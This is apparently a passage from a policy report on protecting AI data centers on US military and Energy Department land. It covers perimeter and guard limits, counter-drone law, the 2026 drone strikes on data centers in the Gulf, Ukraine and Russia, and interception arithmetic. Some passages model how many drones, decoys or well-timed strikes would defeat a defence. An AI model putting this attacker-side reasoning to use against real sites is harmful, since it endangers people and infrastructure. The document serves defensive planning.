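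Infrequent patrols are unlikely to catch a shooter. If a patrol passes a given spot every two hours and the attackers choose their moment at random, it has a one-in-six chance of arriving during a twenty-minute attack. Attackers who have watched the patrols for a week can lower that chance. Base patrols also have little role on private land outside the fence, where a shooter would probably stand.

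The fence does nothing to stop a small drone. A wide buffer makes the drone fly farther, and a patrol might come across the crew before launch, but the crew can launch from a truck in many places a mile or two away. Stopping the drone takes equipment and legal authority that a perimeter does not provide.

Federal trespass law adds less protection than it seems to. Entering a military base for a prohibited purpose is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of six months, and trespassing on fenced Energy Department property can bring up to a year. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the military law still covered a part of an Air Force base crossed by a public road. The law might therefore cover a leased parcel too, though a court could treat a commercial site with its own gate differently. Six months in jail won't deter someone willing to blow up a data center for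 a foreign government. The law is more useful before an attack, when it gives officers grounds to detain someone who is testing the fence or photographing the gate from inside the perimeter. State trespass law gives police much the same power on private land.

### Energy Department guards next door

The guards at the Energy Department's most sensitive sites are far better armed and trained than ordinary security guards. They protect nuclear material against a "design basis threat", a classified description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons and skills. The department tests the guards with mock assaults. It also varies the protection with the material, so a building that holds bomb-grade uranium is guarded much more heavily than an office or a contaminated field.

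A data center next door does not automatically get that protection. The Atomic Energy Act authorizes the department's contract guards to carry firearms to protect property under US jurisdiction at government-owned or government-contracted facilities. SB Energy's servers at Portsmouth would be private property, and some of the land is private too. The department might be able to extend its guards' duties by agreement, but a site manager would have to consider that an attacker after nuclear material could stage an incident at the data center to draw the guards away.

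The two leading projects, at Portsmouth and Paducah, are also not at the sites that would protect them most. Both sites are former enrichment plants under cleanup, and they probably have smaller guard forces than sites that hold bomb-grade material, such as Savannah River and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. Even the best-guarded sites can fail badly. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the outside of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The department's inspector general found broken security equipment and a poor response to the alarms. The break-in is a reason not to set p, the attacker's chance of success, close to zero just because the site next door is heavily guarded.

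### Compared with a good private campus

A well-run private campus has most of what a leased site would have: a strong fence, vehicle barriers, cameras, guards at all hours, and badge and fingerprint checks at the doors. The company screens its own employees and calls the local police in an emergency. A big private site can also have plenty of empty land. SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land in Ohio, not much less than the 1,201 acres the Army is offering at Dugway.

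Data centers on private land can also be well guarded. Companies that run commercial nuclear power plants in the United States hire their own armed guards and must be able to defend against a design basis threat set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government could impose a similar standard on the largest AI campuses wherever they are. The cost would be small compared with that of the chips. Keeping 20 armed guards on duty at all times takes about 100 employees. At $150,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, or 0.03 percent of the cost of a $50 billion campus.

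The likely security gain from federal land thus depends on the lease. A parcel with its own fence and gate probably gains little: some extra patrols nearby, empty land on one side and a federal trespass charge. A parcel that stays behind the base's gates could gain substantial protection against a car bomb or an intruder on foot, because an attacker has to get past two sets of guards, but it would still gain little against a rifle fired from outside the fence.

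A tenant that wants more should get the base to name the force that will respond to an alarm, set a maximum response time and practice with the tenant's guards. The Army could still agree to this at Fort Bliss and Dugway, since EconoTimes reported that neither lease was final in late November. The Army has ruled out contributing to the projects and doesn't want to renegotiate its main lease clauses, so the easiest way is probably a separate agreement under which the tenant pays for the service.

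## Counter-drone defense at US bases: legal authority and equipment

A small drone launched from outside the fence could reach a data center's transformers within minutes. Legal permission to stop it may be the biggest advantage a base has over private land, because US law generally bars companies from jamming drones or shooting them down.

### Stopping a small drone

Defenders have to detect, identify, track and disable the drone. Radar can detect a drone, but a small one reflects little energy and is easy to confuse with a bird. Radio receivers can pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, and sometimes locate the pilot, but they cannot detect a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting. Cameras and microphones help at short range. Defenders often detect small drones only when the drones are already close, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon broadens counter-drone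 authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases*.

Identification means working out whether the drone is a threat. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast an identification signal, but some careless hobbyists fly without one, and an attacker would too. A camera may show that the drone is carrying a package but not whether the package is a bomb. Tracking then follows the drone accurately enough for defenders to aim at it, and the recorded path may lead police to the launch point.

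The least destructive way to stop a drone is to jam its radio link. Many commercial drones respond by landing or flying back to where they took off. Jamming satellite navigation can make a drone lose its way, and some systems take control of a drone by imitating its pilot's signals. None of these methods works reliably on drones that navigate by camera or that are steered through a long fiber-optic cable, as many are in Ukraine. Guns, nets, interceptor drones, lasers and microwave weapons can stop those drones, but falling wreckage and stray bullets can injure people or damage property on the ground.

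The crew has little time to identify a drone, get permission to act and stop it. A drone flying at 20 meters a second (45 miles an hour) that appears on radar at 1,000 meters is 50 seconds from its target. If identification and permission take 30 seconds, the crew has 20 seconds left and the drone is 400 meters away. A crew that needs five seconds to stop each drone could stop four, so if ten arrived together, most would get through.

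Soldiers in a war zone can often jam anything suspicious, but jamming in the United States can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). This is a concern at Fort Bliss, which is right next to El Paso's commercial airport. Federal law also treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be the crime of destroying an aircraft. Taking control of a drone can count as computer hacking, and intercepting its signals can count as wiretapping.

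In November 2026, five departments, including Defense, Energy and Transportation, signed an agreement under which the FAA will quickly review the safety of proposed counter-drone systems. The FAA can restrict the airspace around a system if it thinks the risk to aircraft is too high. The departments have not published the text, so it is hard to tell how much sooner a base will get its equipment working.

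### What section 130i allows

Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, sets several of those criminal laws aside for the military at certain places, known as covered facilities. It allows the Secretary of Defense to authorize staff to track a drone, intercept its signals, warn its pilot, jam it, take control of it, confiscate it or destroy it with reasonable force. Before they jam or shoot, staff must identify or warn the pilot where practicable, unless doing so would endanger people.

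A covered facility has to meet three conditions. The Secretary must identify it through a risk assessment, it must be in the United States, and it must relate directly to one of the military missions on a list. Until December 2025 the list had nine entries:

- nuclear deterrence
- missile defense
- national security space
- protection of the president, the vice president and the next in line
- air defense of the United States
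- combat support agencies, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency
- certain special operations activities
- production, storage, transport or disposal of high-yield explosive munitions
- the Pentagon's major test ranges

The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, added two more. One is help for civilian officials responding to incidents with nuclear, biological, chemical or explosive weapons. The other is much broader and covers other property that the Defense Department owns, leases or operates and keeps closed to the public. A site qualifies only if the Defense Secretary decides that it is critical to national defense and certifies this to the Attorney General, the Transportation Secretary and several congressional committees.

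The act also allowed trained contractors to operate the equipment and extended the authority to the end of 2030. Congress had already postponed an earlier deadline twice, in 2019 and 2023, so it will probably postpone this one too. Still, the data center at Dugway isn't due to open until fiscal year 2029, and a 50-year Air Force lease would outlast the current authority by decades.

### The Inspector General's warning

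The Pentagon has had trouble applying the law. The most detailed public evidence is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), an advisory dated January 20. The office's staff visited 10 installations where unauthorized drones had appeared and interviewed officials from 31 Defense Department organizations. They found more than 20 policies and other documents on counter-drone systems, most of them secret, and some of the requirements contradicted one another. As of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the military branches kept separate lists of covered facilities, and the lists did not match.

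Even a base with covered status needed approval for its equipment before it could switch on a jammer. A 2020 policy required the base to buy and test the equipment before applying, so its commander had to spend the money without knowing whether the equipment would be approved. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that "a large percentage of installations" had no approval to use counter-drone systems.

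Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, which trains about three-quarters of the world's F-35 pilots, lacked covered status. DefenseScoop reports that its officials therefore couldn't use counter-drone systems to protect the training flights. A Navy office that supervises work at a private shipyard in Newport News, Virginia, could get covered status, but its guards were contractors, and the law at the time gave contractors no authority to operate the equipment. The shipyard is probably the closest existing parallel to a leased data center, because a company runs it and the military has an interest in part of the work there. The inspectors also found that Pentagon policy was unclear about military missions at sites the department doesn't operate.

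Even a base without covered status has an inherent right to defend itself and other Defense Department forces nearby against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, according to a footnote from the DoD Office of Inspector General. But a drone carrying a bomb can look just like one carrying a camera until its last few seconds, and a base never approved for a jammer may have only rifles. The footnote also refers to installations and forces, not a tenant's servers, so it is unclear whether a commander could rely on this right to protect an empty data hall.

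The Pentagon replied that it had already acted. On December 8, 2025, six weeks before the advisory, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a policy that lets commanders defend a larger area around their bases. The policy also defined unauthorized drone surveillance as a threat, allowed bases to share sensor data with other agencies and authorized the leaders of the military branches to designate covered facilities. The Pentagon had created the Army-led Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in August 2025 to coordinate counter-drone work. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, did not dispute the findings, but he said that some of the information was 18 months old and that the task force had been fixing the problems since.

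His point about the dates is fair, and the larger defended area should help, since a drone launched from a truck spends most of its flight outside the fence. The power to designate facilities is not entirely new. A memorandum of August 2018 had already passed the Secretary's responsibilities to the branches, which may be why their lists differed. In December 2024 Congress gave the Pentagon 120 days to issue new counter-drone guidance, and Hegseth signed the policy more than seven months after that deadline.

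Congress has since written the task force into law and told its director to report on how each branch interprets "covered facility" (McNabb, 2025, *NDAA FY 2026*). The best sign of whether the new policy works would be the number of bases that have gained approval since the inspectors' visits, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. In August 2026 the task force still had "a ton of work to do", according to the headline of Vincent (2026), *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*.

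### Whether a tenant could qualify

None of the nine original missions involves commercial computing, so under those missions a tenant would have to rely on its host base to qualify. Many host bases could. Edwards, Dugway and Arnold are major test ranges, Fort Bragg is the home of Army special operations, and the Tooele and Blue Grass depots store ammunition.

But a designation could cover the whole of Edwards or only its runways and test buildings. If it covers the whole base, a data center inside the boundary has a reasonable claim to protection, and the law expressly protects people present at a covered facility. Otherwise, the data center would have to qualify on its own. Training AI models for commercial customers has no direct relation to testing aircraft, and paying rent to a test range probably isn't enough to qualify.

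The broad category that Congress added in December 2025 suits a tenant better. The Air Force owns the land under an Edwards data center, and a fenced data center is closed to the public. However, the tenant owns the building and the chips, and it is unclear whether the law's word "property" includes them. The Secretary would also have to certify the site as critical to national defense. That is plausible for the military's portion of Fort Bliss and for a Top Secret center of the kind the Army now prefers, though such a center might qualify through an intelligence agency anyway. It is harder to argue for a center that the Air Force expects to serve mainly commercial customers, although an administration that regarded frontier training as vital to the country might certify one.

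Even then, the tenant would have no right to protection, because section 130i permits the military to stop drones but doesn't require it to. The tenant also couldn't just train its own guards to use a jammer. The law defines a contractor as someone who works under a Defense Department contract or subcontract, so guards on the tenant's payroll wouldn't qualify. The department could solve this by hiring the tenant's security company to operate the jammer.

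In practice, if a crew at a covered base sees a drone crossing the runway toward the data center, it will act before it knows which building the drone will hit. This would help a tenant in the middle of a base a good deal. It would do much less for a tenant at the edge, behind the separate gate that the Air Force prefers, because a drone could reach that tenant without passing over anything the base needs to defend.

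### Energy Department sites and private land

The Energy Department has its own counter-drone law, the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It allows measures much like the military's, including jamming and force, but only to protect certain nuclear facilities, and a data center at Portsmouth or Paducah is not a nuclear facility. The data center might benefit if guards stopped a drone headed for a covered building next door, but much of the Portsmouth campus in Ohio will be far from any such building.

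On private land, protection depends mostly on the police. The fiscal 2026 defense act included the SAFER SKIES Act, which lets state, local, tribal and territorial agencies disable drones that pose a credible threat to public safety, including at critical infrastructure. Officers must first enroll in a federal program and complete training. They can use only federally approved equipment and must report each use within 48 hours (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, *Drones and National Security*, 2026). The FBI opened a training center for them in Huntsville, Alabama, in November 2025. The Justice and Homeland Security departments had 180 days to publish regulations (AAAE, *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*) and have since issued an interim rule.

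A private campus could therefore have lawful counter-drone defense if a trained sheriff's team were on site with an approved jammer. A team that has to drive there will arrive too late. The sheriff of Pike County, Ohio, a small rural county, is unlikely to keep such a team on duty around the clock unless the state or someone else pays for it.

The company's guards can generally use radar and cameras to watch for drones and call the police, but they can't jam drones or shoot them down. McNabb puts the penalty for unauthorized counter-drone action at up to $100,000 per violation. The Security Industry Association (SIA, 2025), a trade group, wants Congress to extend counter-drone authority to trained security staff at critical infrastructure. A bill on the same problem, the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, is pending.

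| Location of the data center | Who can disable a drone | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Within a covered facility on a base | Authorized military staff and Pentagon contractors | Approval for the equipment |
| On a base without covered status | Military staff, in self-defense | A hostile act or clear hostile intent |
| Energy Department land | The department's guards | A threat to a covered nuclear facility |
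| Private land | Trained police, or federal agents in some cases | A credible threat, and approved equipment |

A base with covered status has a clear advantage over private land because its crew already has a reason to be there and keep watch at night. Without that status, a base may be worse off than a private campus with a well-equipped police team.

### Equipment, money and daily sightings

Most of the equipment is still on order or has not been ordered. In September 2026 the task force and the Army awarded ten companies contracts worth up to $4.15 billion for radars, jammers, gun sights and other counter-drone equipment. The government does not have to order the full amount, and officials had so far committed only $50 million, about 1 percent of the maximum, according to *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026). The task force's director,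 Brigadier General Matt Ross, said that demand had outpaced supply. The Army's head of acquisition said that orders placed through the task force's online marketplace could arrive in less than a month, so a base that has the money and the approval might not wait long for the simpler systems.

Funding for counter-drone defense depends on Congress. The administration asked for $20.6 billion for counter-drone work in fiscal year 2027, more than five times the previous year's amount, but Wakefield and colleagues point out that most of the administration's request for drones and counter-drone technology would need separate legislation. The House spending bill offered the task force $1.4 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into the regular defense budget and lists counter-drone technology among its priorities.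 Congress has extended the previous year's funding until mid-December.

The separate defense policy bill is also stuck. The House passed it 216 to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Neither version appears to have become law, so for now section 130i remains as Congress left it in December 2025. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would have the Army set standards for automated weapons that physically destroy small drones.

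The head of Northern Command, which defends US territory, estimates that unauthorized drones fly over US bases once or twice a day, according to Cory Siskind, who is quoted in Vincent (2026), *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*. Siskind's company sells software for analyzing drone sightings, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but the figure fits an earlier count. In a May 2025 statement from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025), Representative August Pfluger said that the military had detected more than 350 drones at 100 installations in a year. That is about one a day, or an average of one every three or four months at each of those bases.

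Many of the pilots are probably hobbyists who don't know or don't care where they are. The Northern Command chief could not say whether incursions were increasing or better sensors were catching more of them. According to Siskind, some units still logged sightings in a spreadsheet and rebuilt it as a slide for their commander every day. That makes it hard to notice that the same drone has visited three bases in a week, which a commander would want to know if someone were scouting for an attack. A rival that flies over several bases without losing a drone learns something about the defenses and may raise its estimate of p, the chance that an attack succeeds.

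### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked parked aircraft at air bases deep inside Russia with more than 100 small drones, which its agents had hidden in cargo trucks and launched from near the bases. Ukraine said it hit 41 planes. American officials reportedly put the number at about 20, half of them destroyed. The pilots flew the drones from far away, reportedly over Russian mobile phone networks, so guards could not stop the attack by finding a pilot near the fence. Jamming the drones might have meant cutting off phone service in the surrounding area. Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that the operation revealed how exposed American bases might be to a similar attack.

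A data center is a tougher target than a bomber, which has a thin skin and may be full of fuel. A few pounds of explosive would do little to a concrete data hall but could wreck an oil-filled transformer or a row of rooftop cooling units.

The number of drones an attacker needs depends heavily on how many hits it takes to shut the place down. Suppose the defenders stop nine drones in ten, and the fate of each drone is independent of the others. If a single hit is enough, the chance that an attack with n drones succeeds is

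p = 1 − 0.9^n

That is 10 percent for one drone, 41 percent for five and 88 percent for twenty. In the earlier example with a target worth 100, the attack was worth making once p passed 35 percent, so five drones would be enough.

If the site has enough spare equipment that an attacker needs five hits, an attack with twenty drones succeeds only about 4 percent of the time. Without the spares, the defenders would have to stop about 998 of every 1,000 drones to get the same result, which no current system is likely to manage. Spare transformers and cooling units therefore make a modest counter-drone defense far more useful, though still not sufficient against an attack as large as Ukraine's. A hundred drones aimed at one site would score at least five hits about 98 percent of the time, although Ukraine divided its drones among several bases.

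Few attackers could get a hundred armed drones into position near an American base without anyone noticing. Ukraine said its operation took a year and a half to prepare, and a plot that long gives the FBI time to find it. Wakefield and colleagues mention a drone attack planned for an event at the White House in June 2026, which the FBI says it prevented by arresting the suspects.

Steel mesh may be the cheapest way to protect transformers from drones that the police miss. It would stand far enough from the transformers to avoid a short circuit and would make a drone explode before reaching them. A company can put up mesh on a base or on private land without counter-drone authority.

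## Air defense against long-range drones and missiles

The drones that hit data centers in 2026 were small aircraft such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, which can fly more than a thousand kilometers to a programmed target and carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms. Steel mesh would not have stopped them. Stopping such drones or missiles takes radars, guns, fighter jets and guided interceptors. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers that year, in places with very different defenses, so the results give some idea of what air defense could do for an American campus.

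### Iranian attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defense think tank. American and Israeli forces had just killed Iran's supreme leader. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, told customers that the strikes had damaged buildings and cut power, and that firefighting had caused water damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* adds that fire departments shut off both the main power and the backup generators while fighting the fires. About 60 AWS services failed or slowed.

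AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate data centers with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE on the same morning.

RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. A Shahed can easily find a target that big, and an Iranian news agency afterward listed American technology companies' offices and infrastructure as legitimate targets. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that another agency, Fars, claimed Iran had also chosen the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. That claim is harder to believe, because AWS described only a nearby explosion, and a government can easily present a near miss as a success.

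Iran probably didn't know whether the American or Israeli military was using any of the buildings. An Air Force contractor quoted in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* said AWS keeps classified and sensitive US military work in the United States. RUSI suggests Iran also wanted to hurt American companies, scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. It could do all of that without stopping any military computers. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute.

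In mid-September AWS gave up on recovering anything stored only in one of the Emirati zones. It was "unable to restore access," and the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones, which is more than AWS designs its services to withstand. In March AWS had reported trouble in only one Bahrain zone, so much of the damage must have happened, or come to light, later.

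Most customers had already used backups to move elsewhere, but the buildings were not back in service after six months. That is the best evidence so far on how long repairs take, though a company would probably work faster outside a war zone.

The UAE has some of the best air defenses in the region, including American Patriot and THAAD missile batteries. In the first days of the war, its defense ministry reported shooting down more than 90 percent of over 500 Iranian drones, but a few dozen got through. The data centers don't appear to have had any air defenses of their own. Kahn describes the industry's usual security as fences, cameras and controlled entry. Kahn also quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who suggested after the attack that companies building in the Middle East might need "missile defense on data centers".

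### Russian attacks on data centers in Kyiv

Russia attacked Kyiv's data centers and internet providers on four consecutive days in late September, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. On September 23 the strikes hit two internet providers and a central traffic exchange point, and on September 24 they destroyed equipment at two web hosting companies. On September 25 they damaged data centers belonging to Datagroup and Cosmonova. Another strike the next morning destroyed Cosmonova's building, which the company says will never reopen. About 100,000 households in and around the capital lost their internet connection.

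Russia's Defense Ministry said the Ukrainian data centers Russia attacked handled intelligence data for Ukraine's military, and then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. Cosmonova also used backup sites to save its customers' data, but several television channels went off the air.

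Kyiv is probably the best-defended city in Ukraine, but by September its defenses were struggling with a new jet-powered version of the Shahed. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press story, follows a crew whose heavy machine guns could not reach the new drones. The fastest Ukrainian interceptor drones usually fly at 300 to 400 kilometers an hour, too slow to catch the jet-powered Shaheds. Missiles are fast enough, but Ukraine was running low on them.

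Published success rates vary widely. Ukraine used to stop more than 90 percent of propeller-driven Shaheds but only about 60 percent of the jet-powered ones, according to Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Russia's New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop*. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, gives 55 percent for jet drones in the week of the data center strikes. Three days later Ukraine's air force claimed a record 84 percent, counting drones it jammed as well as those it shot down (NV, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). All these figures cover whole raids, so they don't show how likely a particular building is to be hit. They also come largely from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to make them look good.

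### Ukrainian attacks on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine answered by attacking Yandex, Russia's biggest internet company. On October 8, drones started a fire at its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, which housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI. Satellite images suggest that a whole wing burned down.

On October 9 drones disabled several modules at Kaluga, which Yandex had called its most powerful data center. Yandex designed that site for 63 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the planned Ohio campus, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Yandex had blurred both sites on its online maps, but this did not prevent the strikes. A third strike, on October 11, completely shut down a center in Vladimir.

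Three days later Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo on the Volga. The building was to hold about 120,000 servers and open in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank confirmed the attack and said its services were running normally, as expected for an unfinished building. An attacker who wants to delay a rival's AI might well prefer to strike during construction, before the owner has installed chips or posted guards.

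Computing specialists first thought the fires had badly damaged all three Yandex supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports that soot could have reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air, and that new Nvidia chips could take years to get. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that Yandex said on October 26 that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. The company has every reason to reassure its customers and investors, and it said the machines were still switched off. If the statement is true, Ukraine destroyed the buildings but not the supercomputers, which were the most valuable equipment inside.

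Videos show people or automatic turrets at the Yandex sites firing small arms at the drones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026). None of the three sites was in the Moscow region, where Russia has concentrated its air defenses. Meduza concludes that Russia lacks the resources for layered defenses anywhere else, and that guns at a single site cannot stop a mass attack.

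| Target | Known air defense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | Strong national defenses, none known at the sites | Two direct hits, and one zone lost for good |
| Amazon, Bahrain | National and US defenses, none known at the site | Region offline in September |
| Data centers in Kyiv | The capital's defenses, weak against jet drones | Cosmonova's center closed, others damaged |
| Yandex, three sites | Small-arms fire | Two sites shut down, one partly disabled |
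| Sberbank, Balakovo | Not reported | Building damaged during construction |

### How defended bases fared

The bigger US bases in the Gulf were much better protected than the data centers, with missile batteries nearby, crews on alert and shelters for their staff. In June 2025, after giving warning, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region. The defenders stopped 13, and the other wrecked a dome housing communications equipment.

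The 2026 campaign was far larger, and the bases did worse. Iranian weapons damaged the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain, and a drone killed six American soldiers at an operations center in the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba. Neither the Pentagon nor the Gulf governments appear to have published a count of launches and hits for each base.

A count of hits is misleading without the number of launches at each target. Suppose Iran sent 200 drones at a base that stops 95 percent of them, and two at a data center with no defenses. The base takes ten hits and the data center two, so the base looks worse protected, even though each drone aimed at the data center was twenty times as likely to hit. Iran did target bases heavily, and probably used its best missiles on them.

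Even a proper hit rate would not settle the comparison between bases and data centers. Bases also have medical teams, thick walls and wide gaps between buildings, which reduce the damage from a hit. Military censors hide some of that damage, while AWS customers notice an outage within seconds. No one outside the Iranian military knows how many drones it sent toward data centers and lost on the way, so the success rate of those attacks cannot be compared with the rate for attacks on bases.

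The Russian case has the same problem. Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six largest data centers, and none of those three is near Moscow. Moscow's defenses may have stopped attacks there, or Ukraine may have picked easier sites. Meduza reports that nearly 200 drones were flying toward Moscow on the night of the Balakovo strike.

The attacks indicate that good national defenses don't protect every building, because a country that shoots down nine drones in ten still takes dozens of hits from a large campaign. They also indicate that machine guns at the site aren't enough. Kyiv's experience suggests that even strong defenses become much less effective when the attacker starts using faster drones. Nobody has yet attacked a data center that had its own modern missile defense, so there is no direct evidence on the arrangement that supporters of base siting have in mind.

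### The arithmetic of interception

The earlier calculation for small drones also applies to large ones. If defenders stop each drone with probability s, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n drones gets through is 1 − s^n, and the average number that get through is n × (1 − s). Out of 20 drones, an average of two get past a defense that stops 90 percent, and 0.4 get past one that stops 98 percent. The table shows the chance that at least one gets through, with the 55 percent from Kyiv for comparison.

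| Share of drones stopped | At least one of 1 | At least one of 5 | At least one of 20 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 98% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |

Defense therefore helps most against small attacks. An undefended site is almost certain to suffer at least one hit whether the attacker sends one drone or twenty. A defense that stops 90 percent of drones cuts that chance by 90 percentage points for a single drone but by only 12 for twenty. In the earlier example, five drones were enough to make it worthwhile to attack a site with a 90 percent defense, but the rival would need 22 against a 98 percent defense.

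That reasoning assumes that one hit is enough to disable the site. The defense cuts average damage by 90 percent whatever the size of the attack, so a site that can absorb a few hits benefits even in a big raid. The Gulf strikes suggest that absorbing hits may be difficult, since an explosion in Bahrain that missed the building still caused a long power outage. Interception doesn't fully solve this, because a drone shot down directly overhead can still fall on the site.

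In a real attack, the chance of stopping one drone depends on the others, and this dependence can help either side. One common reason for it is that the defenders run out of ammunition. Suppose a battery can engage 12 drones before it has to reload, and stops each of them with probability 0.9. Against ten drones, it lets one through on average. Against 20, it lets through an average of 1.2 of the first 12 and all of the other eight, for a total of 9.2. An attacker who knows the size of the magazine can send cheap decoys to empty it.

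Defenses can also fail all at once. A battery might depend on a radar that works 90 percent of the time, stopping every drone when the radar works and none when it doesn't. Each drone still has a 90 percent chance of being stopped, and an average of two out of 20 still get through. But the chance that any get through falls from 88 percent to 10, and if any do, all 20 do. This is better for a site that one hit would shut down, but worse for a site that can survive four, because the chance of five or more hits rises from about 4 percent to 10.

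The attacker can also choose when to strike. If a spy or satellite reveals that the radar is down for repairs, an attack that day has a close to 100 percent chance of success, regardless of the yearly average.

The value of s isn't fixed either. Russia roughly quadrupled the share of its drones that got through by putting jet engines on them. A defense's success rate against current weapons is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against later ones, which matters particularly for an American campus that is supposed to operate for decades.

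### What drones and interceptors cost

Most Western estimates put the price of a propeller-driven Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, and jet-powered versions cost more. The newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs the US Army about $4 million, and crews often fire two at each target. Stopping 20 Shaheds that way would use $160 million worth of missiles to destroy about $700,000 worth of drones.

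The ratio of more than 200 to 1 matters less than how the cost of the missiles compares with the damage they prevent. The $160 million is about 0.3 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus, and would be worth spending to save a single data hall. Supply is a bigger problem than price. Lockheed Martin made around 600 of these interceptors in 2025 for the United States and all its allies, so defending one campus for one night would use nearly 7 percent of a year's production. The company plans to make many more, but other customers will be competing for those too.

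Cheaper weapons make much more sense against slow drones. A Ukrainian interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars, and a laser-guided rocket fired from an American fighter costs a few tens of thousands. Against propeller-driven Shaheds, the defender may spend less than the attacker. Jet-powered drones remove this advantage for now. Ukrainian manufacturers told the Associated Press that they might need up to six months to build enough new, faster interceptors and train pilots to fly them.

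Cost is a minor obstacle for the attacker. If defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, sending 20 drones instead of four raises the chance of at least one hit from 34 to 88 percent and costs about $560,000 more. Getting 20 drones within range of the United States undetected would be harder. Shaheds launched from a freighter in the Gulf of Mexico could in theory reach Paducah, but hiding the launch crew and then denying responsibility would be much more difficult than buying the drones.

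### What protects bases inside the United States

Almost no US base has its own defense against cruise missiles or large drones. The main exception is the area around Washington, where the Army keeps short-range missile batteries on duty. Elsewhere, the country relies on radars and on armed fighter jets on alert at a limited number of airfields. A separate system in Alaska and California has 44 interceptors for stopping a few intercontinental missiles from a country like North Korea. It can't shoot down drones or cruise missiles, and the government never designed it to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack.

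Placing a data center at Fort Bliss would not by itself protect it from air attack, even though the base houses much of the Army's air defense force, including Patriot and THAAD units. Those units use Fort Bliss to train and to store their equipment before they deploy to places such as the Gulf. A launcher parked in a motor pool, without live missiles or a crew on alert, can't defend anything. The same is true at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, which also host air defense brigades and are on the Army's list for data centers.

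Those units would need an order from the Pentagon to mount a defense. Crews would have to set up radars and launchers, load live missiles and keep watch day and night, with clear rules about firing near El Paso's commercial airport. They would have very little warning, because a radar ten meters above flat ground can't detect a missile flying at 50 meters until it is about 40 kilometers away. At 800 kilometers an hour, the missile would arrive three minutes later, while a propeller-driven Shahed would take about 13 minutes. A radar on an aircraft or tower would give more warning.

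The Army has only about fifteen Patriot battalions, and commanders in Europe, Asia and the Middle East all want more. A president is very unlikely to keep one in Texas in peacetime to guard a mostly commercial data center. During a crisis, the Army could move a battery to Fort Bliss faster than to private land in Ohio, because Fort Bliss already has the crews and repair shops. Dugway and Tooele would not have this advantage.

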